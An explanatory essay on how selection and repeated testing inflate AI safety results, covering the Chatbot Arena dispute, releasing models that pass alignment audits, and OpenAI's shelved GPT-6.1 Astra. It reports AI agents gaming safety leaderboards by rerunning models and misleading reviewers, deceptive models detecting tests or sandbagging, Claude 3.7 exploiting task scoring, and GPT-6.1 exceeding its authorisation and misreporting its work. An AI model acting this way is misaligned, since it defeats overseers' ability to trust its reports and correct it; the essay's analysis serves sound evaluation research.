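The configuration that is truly the safest of the twenty has an average failure rate of 3.1%. The developer usually finds that one, or one nearly as safe, with 2,000 requests, but often doesn't with 200.

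Economists and statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, but they measure it in different ways. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, sets out several definitions. One is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, which is 1.5 points for the chatbot (1.6% against 3.1%). Another is the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the option that won, which is 2.4 points (1.6% against 4.0%). The second gap matters to readers of a system card because users will get the configuration the developer chose.

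The same result appears in studies of AI systems that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it and notes that it matches the breeder's equation, in which the average improvement in the next generation equals the measured superiority of the selected parents multiplied by heritability. Heritability corresponds to the surviving share.

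That paper also shows that the curse can occur with a single candidate. Suppose a proposed change makes a system worse by some amount, and the test has random error of the same size. The test measures the change correctly on average, but if the system accepts only changes that appear to help, the harmful ones it accepts look better than they are by about 1.5 times that amount. Similarly, if the chatbot's developer tested one configuration with a true failure rate of 5% and published the result only if it passed, the published rate would average 2.6%.

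### Twenty-seven private variants on Chatbot Arena

A public dispute in 2025 tested these ideas on real scores, though the scores measured which answers people prefer, not safety. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model. On the usual scale for such scores, visitors prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

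Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased variants at once and publish a score only for the one they preferred. They counted 27 variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants and Amazon had 7. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place.

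Private variants appear under code names such as "kronus" and "goose", so the researchers had to identify their owners. From January to March 2025 they used a script to collect 5,864 comparisons, asking both models who they were in most of them. Asking this invalidates the vote, so the script should not have affected the rankings. The researchers assigned a variant to Meta if its answers named Meta.

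This method is only approximate, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The variant "kronus" named Meta in 73 replies, but two of the 27 variants did so in only one reply each. A model's answer about who made it can also be wrong. LMArena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt on to another model, mostly answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify the owners of another 14 models.

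The script showed that the variants existed but not how they scored, so the researchers could not check whether Meta published the highest-scoring one. Yang and Chen later wrote that Meta "released the best" of its 27 variants, which is more than the evidence supports.

### A simulation and two experiments

To estimate how much a company gains from private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average true score of 1200. They recorded the highest score found as the number of variants rose from 0 to 50. In the second version of their preprint, the summary of findings puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text puts it at about 50 points from 20 variants. These figures cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum.

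By the best-of-*k* arithmetic, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27. The two gains therefore depend on different assumptions about how much scores vary. Singh and colleagues' NeurIPS slides give neither standard deviation. It would be unwise to quote either gain as the value of private testing.

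In a second simulation in the preprint, one company has the weaker family of models but tests many variants and publishes the best, while another has the stronger family and submits a single model. The weaker family can end up ahead. In the chatbot example, a developer whose twenty configurations all have a true failure rate of 5% would report 2.4% on average. A rival with a true rate of 3.5% that ran one test would report 3.5% on average and look less safe.

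The researchers, several of whom work at Cohere, also tested the effect on the live leaderboard with Cohere models. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names, and two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The margins in the table give the uncertainty on either side of each score.

| Entries | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
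|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies (8B) | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Two different versions (32B) | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Taking the better of two such entries would add about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap is probably too large to be luck alone. But the paper describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those obtained, so the gap is larger than a typical one. Two pairs also give little basis for estimating what a company gains by testing 27 variants.

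### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed the size of the effect and said that it soon disappears. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on how much the variants' scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and left out the voting. Since the main text of the preprint's second version describes simulated votes, the researchers may have redone the simulation after this criticism and left an old figure in the summary.

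The note also separates real differences between variants (τ) from luck due to a limited number of votes (σ). LMArena counts only the luck as bias, because it considers helping a company find its best model part of a benchmark's purpose. It simulated 50 identical entries with real voting data, and the best of them gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

Much of the disagreement comes from different values of σ. Cohere's identical copies had a standard error of about 11 points. If a company entered 27 equally good variants with errors that large, the best would beat the average by about 22 points through luck alone. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible if each entry receives more votes. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. Both estimates are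 well below 100 points, but either could move a model several places where scores are close together.

LMArena also points out that the two identical copies have overlapping intervals, so chance could explain the difference between their scores. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that is free to publish the higher of two statistically equal scores will benefit from chance every time.

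The reply is stronger on what happens after release. LMArena keeps collecting votes on a published model, and those votes played no part in choosing it, so the luck in the original score fades as they come in. If a model had 2,000 votes when the company chose it, and the published score pools all votes, half of the original luck remains after 2,000 more. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the published model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The label would warn readers in the first weeks, when a new model gets most of its press coverage.

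The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test variants privately. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both Cohere and LMArena had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena was defending its own product.

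A safety score in a system card usually has no equivalent of these fresh votes. The developer runs the 200 requests before release and publishes the result, and any luck in that result is never averaged out. LMArena's best argument therefore applies to a system card only if somebody tests the released model again on new requests.

### Research agents that tried their luck

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026, shows the same behaviour on safety tests. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train safer models. Each group of five worked on one kind of failure, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program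 then scored the trained model on several safety benchmarks and posted the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs. A second AI system read the records and flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In most of the other 13 cases, the agent had copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or tried to mislead the system that reviewed proposals.

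Only one of the 39 cases that the monitor caught reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None became the method that the researchers reported. The count excludes any cases that the monitor missed, and the researchers say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Repeating a test can make a report more or less accurate, depending on how the team reports the results. If the chatbot's team tested one configuration three times on fresh sets of 200 requests and reported the average, the standard error would fall from 1.54 points to 0.89. If the team reported only the lowest of the three rates, the published figure would be about 1.3 points too low on average.

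Selection also affected the study's main result, without any cheating. The study compared the agents' best methods with ideas from 28 human researchers. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" because it comes from the best of roughly 150 methods, chosen by noisy scores. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

To limit this bias elsewhere, the researchers used separate tests to develop methods, choose among them and check the chosen ones. The agents tried to raise their scores on one group of benchmarks and never saw a separate, held-out benchmark. The method at the top of each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of failure. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, which made those scores a biased measure of the chosen methods. They therefore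 tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. These methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison, so much of the improvement was real, although the best results contained some luck.

One later experiment in the study lacks this protection. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, this time aiming to raise the Petri score itself. The best set produced a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because the agents used the same measure to pick the best set and to report its score, the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

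### Why reusing a test set once looked harmless

Researchers worried about repeated use of the same test long before developers published system cards, and the older evidence was fairly reassuring. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which updates a competitor's score only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that small, lucky gains don't count. Their paper offers a way to limit the harm from repeated testing, but it does not show that ordinary leaderboards caused little harm.

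Benjamin Recht and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2019. Researchers had used the same ImageNet test images for years to compare programs that recognise objects in photographs. Recht's team closely followed the original procedure to collect new images, then tested existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. The team concluded that the drop came from the new images being slightly harder, not from years of tuning to the old test. In another 2019 study, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

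These results may not carry over to safety tests, for a reason that follows from the shrinkage formula. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so luck shifts an accuracy of 75% by only about 0.2 points, while the programs that Recht's team compared differed by more than 20 points. With τ so large and σ so small, nearly all of a winner's lead remains. But versions of one chatbot may differ by only a point or two, and the usual sets of harmful prompts are far smaller than the ImageNet test. A developer who picks the best-scoring version may therefore see much more of its lead disappear, as in the worked example above, where 70% did.

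Developers can make this worse by repeatedly rewording a system prompt to bring the count down. The formulas in this section don't cover that practice, because they assume a team fixes its 20 configurations before it sees any results. Yang and Chen also exclude searches guided by earlier scores from their statistical guarantee. In such a search, the number of versions tested isn't enough to calculate how much of the final score is luck.

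## When a model is released because it passed

The formulas in the previous section describe a developer that picks the best of several finished configurations. A developer can also respond to a bad result by discarding the model and training another, or by changing the model until it passes. Either way, the developer releases only a model that passed. How strongly that pass supports the model's safety depends largely on what the developer did after each failure.

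A thought experiment with invented numbers shows why. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intends. A model trained with a random idea from the list has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

### Throwing the failures away

Suppose the developer trains 1,000 candidates and tests each one at the end of its training.

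| | Candidates | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Of the 180 candidates that pass, half are aligned. A real developer would train one candidate at a time, discard it if it failed, and stop at the first one that passed. This is equivalent to picking one of the 180 at random, so the released model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

This result follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A pass is nine times as probable for an aligned model (0.9) as for a misaligned one (0.1), so odds of 1 to 9 that the model is aligned become even.

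This calculation doesn't depend on how many candidates were discarded. As in the previous section, more attempts make it more likely that some candidate passes, but under these assumptions the discarded candidates provide no information about the one that passed. The 90 misaligned models that passed by luck are this example's version of the winner's curse, and the 50% already accounts for them.

Discarding failed candidates is expensive because fewer than one in five passes. The developer needs 5.6 attempts on average, and if it can afford only five, there is a 37% chance that none will pass. An even chance that the released model is aligned is little reassurance if the model is powerful, and that estimate depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of candidates were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, the released model would have a 2% chance of being aligned.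 If the developer added a second test that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated errors, a candidate that passed both would have a 90% chance of being aligned, but finding one would take about 11 attempts on average.

### Training against the test

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose every misaligned model that fails the test is only a small adjustment away from a misaligned model that passes. Training works by small adjustments, so it will probably turn each failing model into a nearby one that passes but is still misaligned. Every candidate then passes, and 10% are aligned, as before.

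This 10% is a judgement, unlike the 50%, because the assumptions don't determine which path training takes. Training against a test might also align some models that would not otherwise have been aligned. That seems most likely early in training, before a model can fake good behaviour.

Bayes' rule applies to both methods, using separate numbers for each. The first two rows of the next table show the cases above, and the other two show more invented cases.

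| What the developer does | Aligned before the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Aligned among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards failures | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trains against the test, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trains against the test, which makes some models aligned | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Trains against the test, which makes most models aligned | 60% | 1 | 60% |

Training against the test can therefore produce the better model. But every candidate passes in both the second row and the fourth, so the developer can't tell from the test which row applies. The developer needs other evidence, such as a test that wasn't used in training.

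The likelihood ratio can even fall below 1. Suppose a test marks models down for admitting mistakes. A mostly honest model that admits its few mistakes may fail, while a dishonest one that denies everything passes. Discarding the models that fail would then make the released model more likely to be dishonest than if the developer had released the first model it trained.

### When the discarded models were not independent

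The 50% figure depends on three assumptions: candidates are independent, the test stays the same, and failures do not guide the next attempt. Independence is the least plausible. Training ideas tend to come from the same group of researchers, who apply them to similar data, and successive runs may differ in only a few settings. If one idea fails because the whole approach is wrong, the others will probably fail too.

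For three invented cases, the table gives the probability that the first candidate to pass is aligned. In each, a random candidate has a 10% chance of being aligned. In the first case, the ideas succeed or fail independently. In the second, they are partly linked, with a 50% chance that a fifth of them work and a 50% chance that none do. In the third, they succeed or fail together, with a 10% chance that all of them work.

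| Failures before the first pass | Unrelated | Partly linked | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% | Below 0.01% |
| Average if the developer never gives up | 50% | 35% | 10% |

When ideas are linked, each failure lowers the odds that a later pass is genuine. In the all-or-nothing case, a single failure cancels out the pass that follows it. A developer that keeps trying until something passes gets an aligned model only 10% of the time, no better than the pessimistic estimate for training against the test.

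Someone who favours discarding can accept all this and reply that the strategy was meant only for a world in which some ideas work and others don't. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, a few ideas will probably fail, so testing for them is still worthwhile. The middle column supports this reply, since discarding raises the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 35%. But the column also shows that the number of failures matters, which is one reason hiding failed attempts can mislead a reader.

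The second premise fails if the team loosens the threshold or rewrites the scoring rule after a few bad results. It can also fail when the test is unchanged, because a newer model may recognise the questions as a test when its predecessors did not, which makes the same score weaker evidence.

As for the third premise, engineers almost always look at what went wrong and choose the next idea accordingly, and they usually want the highest score they can get rather than the first one above a threshold. Such a search falls between the two methods, probably closer to discarding, because a team that sees one verdict per candidate has far fewer chances to exploit the test's weaknesses than a training run that adjusts the model thousands of times. The ImageNet results in the previous section also suggest that a test can be reused this way for years with limited damage, at least if it is large.

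### The argument over Claude 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 included an alignment assessment, in which staff looked for signs of deception, hidden goals and similar problems in Claude Opus 4. In 2025, one reader argued publicly that the methods described there would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a misaligned model.

By this account, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to steer the model towards passing. The critic inferred that Anthropic would continue until a snapshot passed enough tests and then release it, though the card did not state this stopping rule. Any snapshot released this way would pass most of the tests, whatever else was true of it. The model might have learned to behave well only in situations resembling the tests. It might be a deceptive model that detected the tests and behaved well in order to be released.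 Or it might be the first snapshot to pass these particular tests by chance, and be as likely as the others to fail similar tests that Anthropic had not used.

The critic also asked whether a company that had unknowingly released a deceptive model would have published a card much like this one. If so, the likelihood ratio of the published evidence is close to 1, and more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. The critic did not believe that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, but drew most of that confidence from using the model and from a general trust in Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

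Two of the people who wrote the assessment replied. One said the description fitted only mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. For the alignment tests, staff had adapted their methods as they went instead of rerunning a fixed list, and had not retrained the model very hard in response to the results. The same author conceded that adapting the methods only postpones the problem, since a company could keep retraining until its best testers found nothing.

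The other author said the team's actual stopping rule was reasonable confidence that no remaining problem was severe enough to delay the launch. The team gave less weight to tests whose results had already shaped the training. This procedure is more careful than the critic had supposed, but the team did not deliberately hold back any tests until the model was finished. Holding back a set of tests would have answered the lucky-draw objection most directly.

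They also disagreed about the snapshots. The critic thought each extra snapshot gave the model another chance to pass by luck. The second author considered the early snapshots evidence in Claude's favour, because a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point during development, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. That argument is reasonable if such slips were rare from the start. If early snapshots slip and later ones don't, training may have removed the behaviour, or the model may have learned to hide it.

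The authors' most important answer was that they never meant the assessment to be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. They had wanted to publish what they saw, including things that worried them, so readers could judge for themselves. Anthropic based its case for release on capability instead. It believed that Claude Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that protections against misuse were adequate. The author who made this point agreed that the methods would not be enough for future models able to hide their abilities or intentions.

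This answers the charge that the model was released because it passed the alignment tests, since the release decision did not depend on them. The case for release then rests on the capability tests, which raise the same question about selection. A model could also defeat them by deliberately underperforming, though the author thought Claude Opus 4 was too weak to do that without being caught.

The critic's own remedy was to hold some tests back and use them rarely. This is hard to do because each held-back test gives an unbiased result only once. If a model fails one, the developer will try to fix the problem, and from then on that test has also guided development.

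### Rewinding and trying again

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan that accepts repeated testing and tries to limit the damage. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model into an assistant and audits it several times during the process. The audits combine methods that should fail for different reasons, such as inspecting the model's internal workings and provoking it into bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the team looks for the cause, returns to a point in the fine-tuning before the problem arose and tries again with a changed procedure. It repeats this until the audits find nothing, then releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it.

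Rewinding discards part of the failed candidate and restarts from the same pretrained model. The attempts share that model, and the team uses each failure to decide what to change, so they are neither independent nor unguided. This is not quite training against the audit, because the audit result never enters the training objective. The team is supposed to fix the cause of the failure, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. If it does, the next candidate is more likely to be aligned and the audit keeps most of its value. The plan begins to resemble the second row of the earlier table if the team has only removed the symptom.

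According to the essay, every loop applies some selection pressure in favour of models whose problems the audits miss, so a team that succeeds only after many loops should worry that it has found one of those models. The essay calls it plausible that a developer with a full set of excellent audits could repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three audits, a handful of loops could be enough to go wrong.

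Simple arithmetic can reproduce this wide range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every attempt produces a misaligned model, that each audit catches 90% of such models and that the audits' errors are unrelated. Six audits together miss one model in a million, so the chance that a misaligned model has passed every audit is 0.1% after 1,000 loops. Two audits together miss one in a hundred, so the chance is nearly 10% after ten loops. The calculation overstates how reliable six audits are, because a model good at hiding its intentions from one audit is probably good at hiding them from others. Anthropic hopes for audits that are "largely-independent", but how independent real audits are is an empirical question.

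One suggested safeguard is to add new kinds of audit late in the process, which becomes more desirable the more loops the team has needed. A new audit restores some of the evidential value that the earlier ones have lost, because it has not been used to reject any previous candidate. Another safeguard is to have researchers who know all the audits try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the audits are inadequate, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because a real misaligned model might take a form the researchers did not think of.

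Under the plan, the team should also stop if candidates keep failing in the same way, then change its approach and explain why alignment looks so difficult. The all-or-nothing column above gives a reason for this rule, because a long run of similar failures suggests that the candidates share a fault that another attempt won't remove.

The essay gives a modest example from the training of Claude 3.7. Anthropic found partly trained versions cheating on coding tasks by exploiting the way the tasks were scored. It adjusted the fine-tuning, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The finished model still took related shortcuts, and Anthropic judged that it was worth releasing anyway. The loop ended when Anthropic considered the remaining misbehaviour acceptable, so a reader would need to know how much it had been willing to accept.

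### A failed result that became public

Outsiders seldom hear when a developer rejects a candidate model, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of its results in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the task it was authorised to do. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

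Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains how a newer model can do worse. According to the article, GPT-6.1 had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between a model that persists and one that stops to ask permission. A company that tuned its model only for persistence could have recorded steady progress.

A reported failure makes later passes somewhat more informative. If every model a company announces has passed, a reader can't tell whether the models are good or the tests would pass any model. After September 2026 it was clear that OpenAI's tests, and the people interpreting them, could stop a flagship product weeks before its launch. But one failure doesn't show how often misaligned models pass, and the likelihood ratio of a pass also depends on that rate.

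OpenAI disclosed more about its decision than about the measurements behind it. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* relays Jain's statement to the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and adds that the newspaper did not name them. Without the names, outsiders can't check whether a later model passed the same evaluations. A company can also withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays a statement to CNBC in which Jain said that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but described the "extremely high bar" as applying to models it ships to users.

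OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the thought experiment's terms, GPT-6.2 could be a fresh draw or a repaired GPT-6.1. The version number and the short interval suggest, but don't prove, that the two models are closely related. If they are, GPT-6.1's failure has some bearing on how much evidence of safety GPT-6.2's passes provide.

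OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the same day. In its summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. It may be a milder form of the same problem, or OpenAI may have measured something different, but the September reports are too vague to tell which. OpenAI also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In thezvi's view, OpenAI is losing ground because scores have stayed similar while the tests have grown more misleading with each model. This is an example of the second premise failing in practice, although nobody has measured how much the awareness changed GPT-6.2's scores.

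A separate finding shows a problem in GPT-6.2 being fixed. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, tested the model before release and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. OpenAI supplied a configuration with its separate biological filters switched off, so SecureBio could see what the model itself would refuse. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in that condition, but this one refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could carry over to harmful sequences.

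SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and a week later received an updated configuration, which refused 100% of the requests on the same benchmark. Configurations with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the fault mattered mainly for people who bypassed the filters or had permission to use the model without them.

The jump from 2.1% to 100% is far too large to be luck, and it shows that OpenAI changed the behaviour SecureBio had complained about. It is much weaker evidence about other requests, because a model would score 100% whether it had become more cautious about biology in general or had only learned to refuse this particular kind of task. We would need a benchmark that was not used in the repair to distinguish between the two.

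## Observation selection arguments and what they show about reported passes

A published pass has the same weakness as SecureBio's second score if strong and weak developers would both have had a pass to publish. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the way someone obtained evidence limits what they could have observed.

### Eddington's net

The standard example comes from *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), in which the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a fish scientist who explores the ocean with a net. From his catch, the scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures that this net can't catch. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish" (reprinted on the mathematics history site MacTutor).

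Eddington's net stands for our senses and intellect, and the catch for the physical knowledge we obtain with them. Later philosophers have mostly used the story to defend the onlooker. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, describes someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This catch would be good evidence that the pond has few smaller fish if the net took fish at random, but it is no evidence of that if the net can't hold smaller fish.

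The scientist's claim about gills is more reliable than his claim about length, because the net doesn't sort animals by how they breathe. But the net can still bias the claim about gills, since many of the smallest sea animals, which slip through the holes, have no gills. Similarly, publishing only passes mainly distorts the reported rate of unsafe answers, but it can also distort anything that varies with that rate. If the configurations that pass tend to refuse too much, published results will make chatbots look more unhelpful than they are.

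### The principle in symbols

Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, starts from a simple rule. Let E be the evidence and let H₁ and H₂ be two rival hypotheses. E favours H₁ over H₂ if

P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂),

where P(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. Dividing the left side by the right gives the likelihood ratio.

In Kotzen's version of the fishing story, a pond holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and the net brings up exactly one fish on every throw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "mostly" means 80%. If the net takes fish at random, a large fish has a probability of 0.8 in the first pond and 0.2 in the second, so catching one gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the holes are so wide that only large fish stay in, the probability is 1 in both ponds and the ratio is 1. The angler who ignores the holes breaks what philosophers call the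 requirement of total evidence, the rule that people should reason from everything they know. A natural correction is to add the information about the net, I, to both sides and compare

P(E | H₁ and I) with P(E | H₂ and I).

The ratio drops to 1 only because this net always catches a fish. Suppose instead that each throw meets one random fish, and that small fish escape through the holes. The net will then come up empty 80% of the time in the pond of mostly small fish and 20% of the time in the other. A large fish in the net again gives a ratio of 4, the same as with a finer net. A catch from a selective net is therefore worthless as evidence only if the net was going to catch something in either pond.

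### The argument about published passes

The argument against trusting published passes copies the version in which every throw brings up a fish.

1. The developer publishes a result only if it is a pass.
2. A published pass would therefore have appeared whether or not the developer's systems are robust.
3. Evidence that would have appeared either way favours neither hypothesis.
4. So the published pass does not favour robustness.

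If a developer publishes only passes, any result it publishes will be a pass, but it may not publish a result at all, because a weak developer may search and find nothing it can publish. The rule alone therefore doesn't answer the critic of the Claude 4 system card who asked whether a company with a deceptive model would have published much the same card.

How often that happens depends on how weak the developer is and how long it searches. The next table again uses the invented chatbot, which passes if at most 6 of 200 answers are unsafe. All of a developer's configurations are assumed to have the same true failure rate and independent results.

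| True failure rate | Chance that a single configuration passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (robust) | 0.89 | Almost 1 |
| 5% (weak) | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 8% (very weak) | 0.003 | 0.06 |

If the developer tests one configuration, a pass is about seven times as probable at a failure rate of 2% as at 5%. If it tests twenty and publishes any pass it finds, the ratio is less than 1.1, so statement 2 is nearly true and the reader can infer almost nothing from the pass about which of these two developers published it. But the ratio for the same published pass is still about 17 against the very weak developer, because that developer would usually have found no pass to publish. Shared prompts help the reader a little, because they lower the chance that the 5% developer finds a pass.

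*Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* defines these effects in terms of how a shift from one process of observation to another changes the degree to which possible observations discriminate between hypotheses. Selection effects can therefore be larger or smaller. Moving from reporting one planned test to reporting the best of twenty is such a shift, and it removes most of the evidence about one pair of developers but only part of the evidence about another.

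Statement 2 also fails if the reader is asking about the released model rather than the developer's systems in general. If the developer in the previous section's thought experiment kept discarding candidates until one passed, it was certain to have a pass to publish, so the pass was no evidence about the quality of its training ideas. The pass still made the released candidate more likely to be aligned. It should therefore somewhat reassure a buyer who wants to use that one model, but it gives a regulator little reason to trust the company's next model. If the candidates all share a fault, the pass shouldn't reassure the buyer much either.

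### A published pass as evidence of many attempts

A pass that is weak evidence of robustness may still be evidence of how the developer found it. Bradley (2009) explains this with an urn example in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*. A fair coin toss determines whether the urn holds one ball or two, and a further toss for each ball determines whether it is big or small. Someone then takes out a ball, and it is small.

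If the ball came through a hole that only small balls fit through, the evidence favours two balls. An urn with two balls contains at least one small ball with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an urn with one, so the probability of two balls rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If the hole was large enough for any ball, a small ball is equally probable from either urn, and the probability of two balls stays at 1/2. Reporting only that "a small ball came out" would be accurate in both cases.

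Bradley applies the same reasoning to a dispute about dice. Ian Hacking described a person who walks into a room just before someone throws two dice, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many throws. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy, since one throw is no more likely to be a double six because others took place. But suppose the person was asleep and had asked a friend to wake them only for a double six. Being awake to see one is now good evidence of many throws, because if there had been only one, the friend would probably not have woken them. Hacking blamed the fallacy on the person having evidence about one specific throw. Bradley disagrees, because the sleeper also sees one specific throw and reasons correctly. Bradley concludes that the inference depends on the procedure that brought the throw to the person's attention.

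An inspector who arrives unannounced and watches whatever test is running is like the person who walks into the room. A pass gives the inspector no reason to suspect that many other tests were run. A customer who hears from the developer only when something passes is more like the sleeper, and a published pass gives that customer some reason to think the developer tried repeatedly. This reason is strong only if a pass was unlikely on a single attempt, so the customer has little cause for suspicion when a developer known for robust models announces a pass on an easy test.

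### The survivor of the firing squad

Statement 3, that evidence which would have appeared either way favours neither side, looks harder to dispute. But whether evidence would have appeared either way depends on what the reader takes for granted. Philosophers have argued about this when discussing the origin of the universe. The constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity, seem to fall within the narrow range that permits life, and some people infer that a designer chose them. Critics reply that nobody could have observed values outside that range, because a universe without life would have no observers.

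John Leslie answered the critics in *Universes* (1989) with a story about an execution in which a squad of marksmen fires at a prisoner and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, so in one sense he was bound to find himself alive. Leslie thought the prisoner would be foolish to stop at that explanation, because he has every reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

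Bostrom argues that we cannot infer from the existence of intelligent life on Earth whether such life is common or rare on similar planets, if it would have arisen somewhere under either hypothesis. But if one hypothesis made life so improbable that it would probably have arisen nowhere, our existence counts against that hypothesis. Similarly, random fire would probably have left no survivor in the lone prisoner's case, so his survival counts against it, as Leslie thought.

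Elliott Sober took the opposite view in a paper on the design argument. He held that the facts about the prisoner's process of observation must include his being alive to observe anything. Given that, the prisoner is certain to find himself alive whether the marksmen aimed to miss or fired at random, so his survival favours neither hypothesis. Bradley points out that on Sober's view the prisoner also cannot conclude that the guns jammed or held blanks, and finds the view highly implausible.

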